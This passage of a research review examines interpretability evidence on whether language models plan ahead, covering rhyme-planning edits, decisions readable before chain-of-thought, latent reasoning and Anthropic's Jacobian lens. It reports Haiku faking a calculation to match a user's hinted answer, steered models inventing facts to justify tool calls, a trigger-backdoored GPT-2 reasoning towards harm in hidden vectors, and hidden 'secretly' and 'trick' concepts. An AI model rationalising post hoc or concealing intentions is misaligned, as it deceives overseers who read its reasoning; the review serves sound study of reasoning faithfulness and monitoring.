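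The last experiment in the September paper avoids this problem because it doesn't use features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and copied every layer's activations at the line break from one poem to the other. Gemma 2 2B then wrote the fourth line. It used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit, a difference that chance could easily produce. Without the edit, the model used its own poem's rhyme in 357 lines. If the line break normally supplied the rhyme, the edit should have switched a large share of those to the other poem's rhyme.

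The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they held some information about the word before the break. As in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this information had no detectable influence on the rhyme.

Jacopin also partly reran Maar and colleagues' steering. The share of rhyming lines fell from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B and rose by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B. This confirms that steering affects rhyming, but it is a weak replication because Maar and colleagues' main finding was that steered models switch to a chosen rhyme, which a drop in rhyming doesn't show.

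### Whether steering at the rhyme word shows planning

An edit at "fright" has much the same effect as replacing the word with "fear" in the prompt. The model would then rhyme with "fear" whether it had prepared the rhyme from the start or ignored it until the last word. A high success rate at this position therefore shows that the model can rhyme and that the edit changed the sound it has to match, but not that the model chose anything in advance.

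The same applies to the sound features that Hanna and Ameisen edited at the end of the first line in Qwen-3. They count this as forward planning, but their own definition requires a representation of the later word or concept, and the sound "-ight" qualifies only if a sound counts as a concept. Ma and Rui define a causally active planning site as a position where replacing the activations redirects the rhyme. By that definition, the position of "fright" would also be a planning site, but they treat it differently and describe models that depend on it as conditioning on the word.

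Evidence that a model prepares for a rhyme has to come from the words before it. The refilling test by Maar and colleagues provides such evidence for all 23 models, and its result doesn't depend on where the rhyme is stored. At every token of the second line, attention heads could read "fright" again and make words that suit an "-ight" ending slightly more likely. So Qwen3 and Llama-3 models can prepare for a rhyme even though they have no usable plan at the line break.

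### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Model | Position edited | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | line break | suppressing and injecting features | new last word, and different words leading up to it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | last word of first line | steering vector | new rhyme about as often as normal rhymes, in most models |
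| Maar and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B | line break | steering vector | slightly weaker than at the last word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 8B and 14B | end of first line | suppressing and amplifying features | new exact rhyme in about 40% of lines |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | line break | patching | new rhyme in 63% of lines at the best layer |
| Ma and Rui | 13 other models, up to 70B | line break | patching | new rhyme in 0% to 7% of lines |
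| Jacopin, April | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | every token of a nearly finished poem | suppressing and injecting features | effect mainly at the last token |
| Jacopin, September | Gemma 2 2B | line break | patching | new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines |

Sorting the results by the position of the edit resolves much of the disagreement. Edits at the last word of the first line work in nearly every model, and edits at the line break work in Haiku and two Gemma models. Jacopin's April result fits neither group because the prompts left the model only one word to write.

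Size partly explains why only some models store a usable rhyme at the line break. Within Gemma-3, the effect is absent up to 12 billion parameters and strong at 27 billion, and Jacopin's models are all smaller than that. But Gemma-2-9B also shows the effect, and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't, despite being much larger.

Both open models with the effect are Gemma models, which suggests that something in their design or training causes it, but Ma and Rui don't identify what. One possible cause is that Gemma has separate tokens for a comma and the line break after it, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them. This can't be the full explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models divide text the same way and don't show the effect. The number of layers doesn't explain it either, since Gemma-3-27B has 62, Qwen3-32B has 64 and Llama-3.1-70B has 80.

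The choice of features seems to matter more than the choice between steering and patching, since Ma and Rui got the same pattern with both methods. Nobody has yet traced features back from the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B to see whether the model holds candidate words at the line break, as Haiku does.

Patching could also miss a stored rhyme. When researchers patch only the line break, "fright" stays in the text, so the two positions point to different rhymes, and a model that uses both might always follow "fright". Blocking attention from the second line to "fright", while leaving the line break unedited, would show whether the stored rhyme is enough by itself. Maar and colleagues ran their blocking test only on Gemma-3-27B, so Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B might also be able to rhyme from the line break when attention to "fright" is blocked.

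## Decisions made before the written reasoning (2025–2026)

A decision about an answer could shape a whole page of reasoning, much as a planned rhyme can shape the few words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found a small example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku can't calculate such a cosine, but it wrote that the value was 0.8, which makes the answer 4. The text looked like an ordinary calculation, but the attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's 4 to get 0.8.

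*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) calls this post-hoc rationalisation. It matters most for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, because people may read that text to check how the model reached its decision.

In the cosine example, the user supplied the answer, so Haiku didn't have to choose one. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied similar cases by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict whether it would argue for the hinted option without mentioning the hint. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a common test based on such hints makes written reasoning look less faithful than it is. Decisions a model reaches without a hint are a better test of early commitment.

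### Choosing a tool before any reasoning

A model that can call outside programs, or tools, has to decide for each request whether to use one. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B (four billion parameters) and GLM-Z1-9B (nine billion), make this choice before they start to reason. In the first benchmark, When2Call, calling a tool is the right action for about 57% of requests. For the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it can't help. In the second, BFCL, the available tools either suit the request or are unrelated to it.

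The researchers recorded whether each response called a tool, then trained linear probes to predict this from the activations just before the first word of reasoning. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random request that led to a tool call than to a random one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations.

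The scores dropped at a point about 5% of the way through the reasoning, but were almost perfect by the end. The early and final probes agreed in over 80% of cases. In the rest, either the early probe misread the model or the reasoning changed the decision.

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a steering vector in the usual way from the activations before responses with and without a tool call. They added it to produce tool calls and subtracted it to prevent them. Each percentage below is the share of 100 requests in which the strongest steering reversed the decision.

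| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call produced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning switched off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning switched off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. It never changed a decision, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect.

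However, they applied the tool vector while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its response, so the vector could have influenced the decision at any point during the reasoning. The rows with reasoning switched off suggest that it did. If the model had already decided before it started reasoning, steering should work about as well without the reasoning, but in three of the four comparisons it worked about half as often or less. Adding the vector only before the first word of reasoning would better test whether the model decides that early.

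### What the steered models wrote

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only available tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it noted the same problem but concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models compare the steered responses with the normal ones and categorize them. When steering produced a tool call and the two judges agreed on the category, 108 of 161 responses invented a fact, a value or a user intention to justify the call. Another 48 mentioned a reason not to call the tool and then dismissed it. When steering prevented a call, outright invention was rare (4 of 88 responses). Most of the 88 wavered between the two actions or hedged at length, though 23 argued smoothly for the new decision.

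These results show that written reasoning can adapt to a decision that researchers have pushed the model towards. They are weaker evidence that the model does this without being pushed. The rate of invention is high partly because the model can't call a tool without making something up when the user hasn't given the information the tool needs.

### Writing on when the answer is already readable

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They compared three ways of finding the model's answer partway through its reasoning:

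- A probe reads the activations so far and predicts which of four options the model will choose.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once.
- A monitor, which is another language model, reads the text so far and says which answer it has settled on, if any.

Linear probes on individual tokens did little better than chance, because no single token reliably holds the answer. The researchers instead used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token and combine the activations accordingly.

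On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probes and forced answering were accurate from the start, well before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions, its text didn't closely track the answer the probe could read.

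They call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided even though the probe can already read its answer with high confidence. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four answer options three times. Throughout, the probe assigned over 90% confidence to the answer the model eventually gave.

But the probe's prediction can change even after it reaches high confidence. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence reached 90% for an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Repeated checking can therefore catch mistakes, even though it looks pointless in some responses.

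Such changes of direction were less common when the model seemed certain. In responses where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%, the monitor found 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in other responses. According to the paper's abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a twofold difference doesn't support so strong a claim. The researchers also found no consistent order between the written changes and shifts in the probe's prediction. In DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations tended to follow the shifts, while in GPT-OSS the written change tended to come first.

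Much of the later text makes little difference to the answer. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% and saved half the tokens. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30% instead.)

### Easy questions and prior tendencies

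An answer that can be read from a model before it writes its reasoning isn't necessarily a plan. If the model knows a fact, the question alone may make the answer readable, just as a probe could predict the 10 in a sequence of even numbers. The model may then write its usual kind of explanation without using the answer to choose the words.

Boppana and colleagues address this partly by varying question difficulty. The early answers mostly disappear on the harder GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that on MMLU-Redux they reflect what the model already knows. Model size also matters, since for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. When forced to answer immediately, the large models can use what they know to do so. But the researchers didn't edit any activations, so they can't show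 that the early answers shaped the reasoning.

For tool decisions, the prompt alone may reveal the choice. Some When2Call prompts list no tools, and in BFCL a probe could do well by detecting that the tools don't match the request. The obvious control is a classifier trained only on the prompt's text, like the baseline Bush and colleagues trained on the raw Sokoban board. The main results in *Therefore I am. I Think* don't include this control. Even with it, an early signal could be a tendency to call tools for certain kinds of requests, which later reasoning can strengthen or reverse.

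Steering comes closer to answering the question because it can show that a signal affects the decision. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, also combined probes with steering and concluded that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. But backward planning also requires the early representation to change the reasoning so that the reasoning leads to the answer. The invented justifications for tool calls come close to meeting this condition, but the steering vector was still active while the models wrote them.

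### When the reasoning changes the answer

On many tasks, the model can't have settled on its final answer in advance, because without written reasoning it gives a different one. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared the two ways of answering on 25 tasks. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Correct when answering at once | Correct after written reasoning |
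|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 9% | 85% |
| Object counting | 41% | 80% |
| Sports understanding | 74% | 79% |
| Movie recommendation | 63% | 53% |
| Average of all 25 tasks | 46% | 69% |

Written reasoning made the most difference in arithmetic and little in sports, where the model could often answer from memory. It also affected the answers in movie recommendation, but made them worse.

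A second experiment in the paper might seem to suggest that the reasoning was unnecessary. Mehrafarin and Konstas took activations from each point in the written reasoning and patched them into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. They sorted the activations by whether the patched model then answered correctly, averaged each group, and computed a direction for that question:

direction ∝ average of successful activations − 0.5 × average of failed activations

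They then turned the activations at the end of the immediate-answer prompt to point in this direction. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, using about a tenth of the usual text.

This doesn't mean the model had the answer before it reasoned. The researchers built each direction from reasoning the model had already written, and needed the correct answer to sort the activations. When they averaged a task's directions and used the average on all its questions, accuracy stayed at 46%.

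Better answers don't prove that the content of the written reasoning matters, because every extra token also gives the model another round of computation. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) separates the written text, the activations behind it and the amount of computation, and points out that meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit on some tasks. Wang also treats probe results alone as evidence of when information appears, not of what it causes. To isolate the effect of the content, researchers would have to change a reasoning step while keeping the amount of computation the same.

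### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Some experimental models replace part of their written reasoning with activations that nobody can read as text. Normally, a model turns its last layer's activations into a word and takes that word as its next input. In a design called Coconut, it skips the word:

written step: next input = representation of the chosen word
latent step: next input = last layer's activations

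Some researchers expect latent reasoning steps, which use vectors instead of words, to allow a kind of search. A vector could in principle hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a word commits the model to one continuation.

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tested whether probes could detect harmful reasoning in latent steps. He trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 10,000 social situations with two artificial triggers in the prompt. One trigger was meant to start immoral reasoning in those steps, and the other to let that reasoning affect the output.

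| Triggers in the prompt | Moral outputs |
|---|---|
| none | 94.2% |
| reasoning trigger only | 91.7% |
| output trigger only | 93.8% |
| both | 12.4% |

Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the output trigger. He then tested them on prompts with only the reasoning trigger and prompts with neither, two groups whose outputs were almost equally moral. The probes' accuracy fell from 89.4% at the first of six latent steps to 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee calls this "plan then suppress", meaning that the model reasons towards harm early and then corrects itself.

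The probe may simply detect whether the reasoning trigger was in the prompt, since the two groups differ by that trigger in both training and testing. The trigger's trace would be strongest at the first latent step and fade later. Ramjee's design rules out detection of the output trigger, but not of the reasoning trigger. He also didn't edit the latent steps. If copying latent vectors from a prompt with both triggers into an otherwise harmless run made it produce immoral output, that would be much better evidence that the vectors contain a harmful plan.

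### Chess moves that don't depend on the latent steps

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) replaced latent steps in a version of Qwen3-14B trained to explain and choose chess moves. Each explanation originally had five written sections, and training replaced the first two with four latent steps. Reinforcement learning then rewarded legal moves, and rewarded better moves more. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%.

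Kshirsagar then changed what filled the four latent steps, before and after the reinforcement learning. The figures are the share of legal moves in the same 100 positions. (The trained model scored 58% in this run instead of 61%, which Kshirsagar attributes to normal variation between runs.)

| What filled the latent steps | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| the model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
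| one average vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% |
| nothing (steps removed) | 44% | 57% |
| padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| zeros | 1% | 9% |

An average vector contains nothing about the current board, and a random one contains no information. Neither reduced the share of legal moves, so the model wasn't using the latent steps to work out which moves were legal. Zeros did great damage, but the model had never received such an input in training, so the damage shows only that it couldn't handle one. A test of the trained model on 1,000 positions gave the same pattern, though removing the steps or filling them with padding did slight but measurable harm.

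Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning mainly helped to shape the weights during training, and that the improvement is stored there. This is a reasonable explanation for the legal moves, but the conclusion covers little beyond them. At every stage, the model matched a chess engine's first choice in only 9% or 10% of positions, which Kshirsagar considers about as good as choosing a legal move at random. So the model had little skill at chess to locate in the weights, and it showed no sign of anything like Leela's look-ahead. It also still wrote the other three sections of its explanation before it moved, and the experiment doesn't show how much it relied on them.

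### Planned words in newer Claude models

The best recent evidence of plan-reading in a leading commercial model comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The paper mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic hasn't published parameter counts for these models.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. Unlike the logit lens that Sandmann and colleagues used on Leela, it converts the activations with a matrix *J* before passing them to the output stage:

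*J* = average of (change in final activations / small change in activations at this layer)
word scores = output stage(*J* *h*)

The average covers the current token and all later ones in 1,000 texts. This matters for finding plans because a word can score highly even if the model isn't about to write it.

In one test, a couplet began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the strengths of the directions for "fight" and "light" and left the rest of the activations unchanged. With this change, the line ended in "morning light".

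The change from "coming" to "morning" meets the condition for backward planning, because an earlier word changed to suit the new ending. Both endings rhyme with "night", so the edit changed the particular word while keeping the rhyme sound, which makes it more specific than most rhyme edits on open models. But the researchers applied the edit at every token, so it doesn't show where the model stores the plan, and a single couplet can't show how often the model plans this way.

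They also read and edited a simple decision. The model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and was told that the last result had made it either happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat or switch, then reply with one letter. Before the reply, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the directions for these words reversed the choice in both versions. Because the model wrote no reasoning, the test shows that an unspoken strategy controlled its action, but not whether such a decision would also shape a written explanation.

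In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that didn't appear in the model's text. In a model the researchers had made prone to writing malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Words like these could alert a developer to a hidden intention, but they don't describe a sequence of actions, and the basic lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token.
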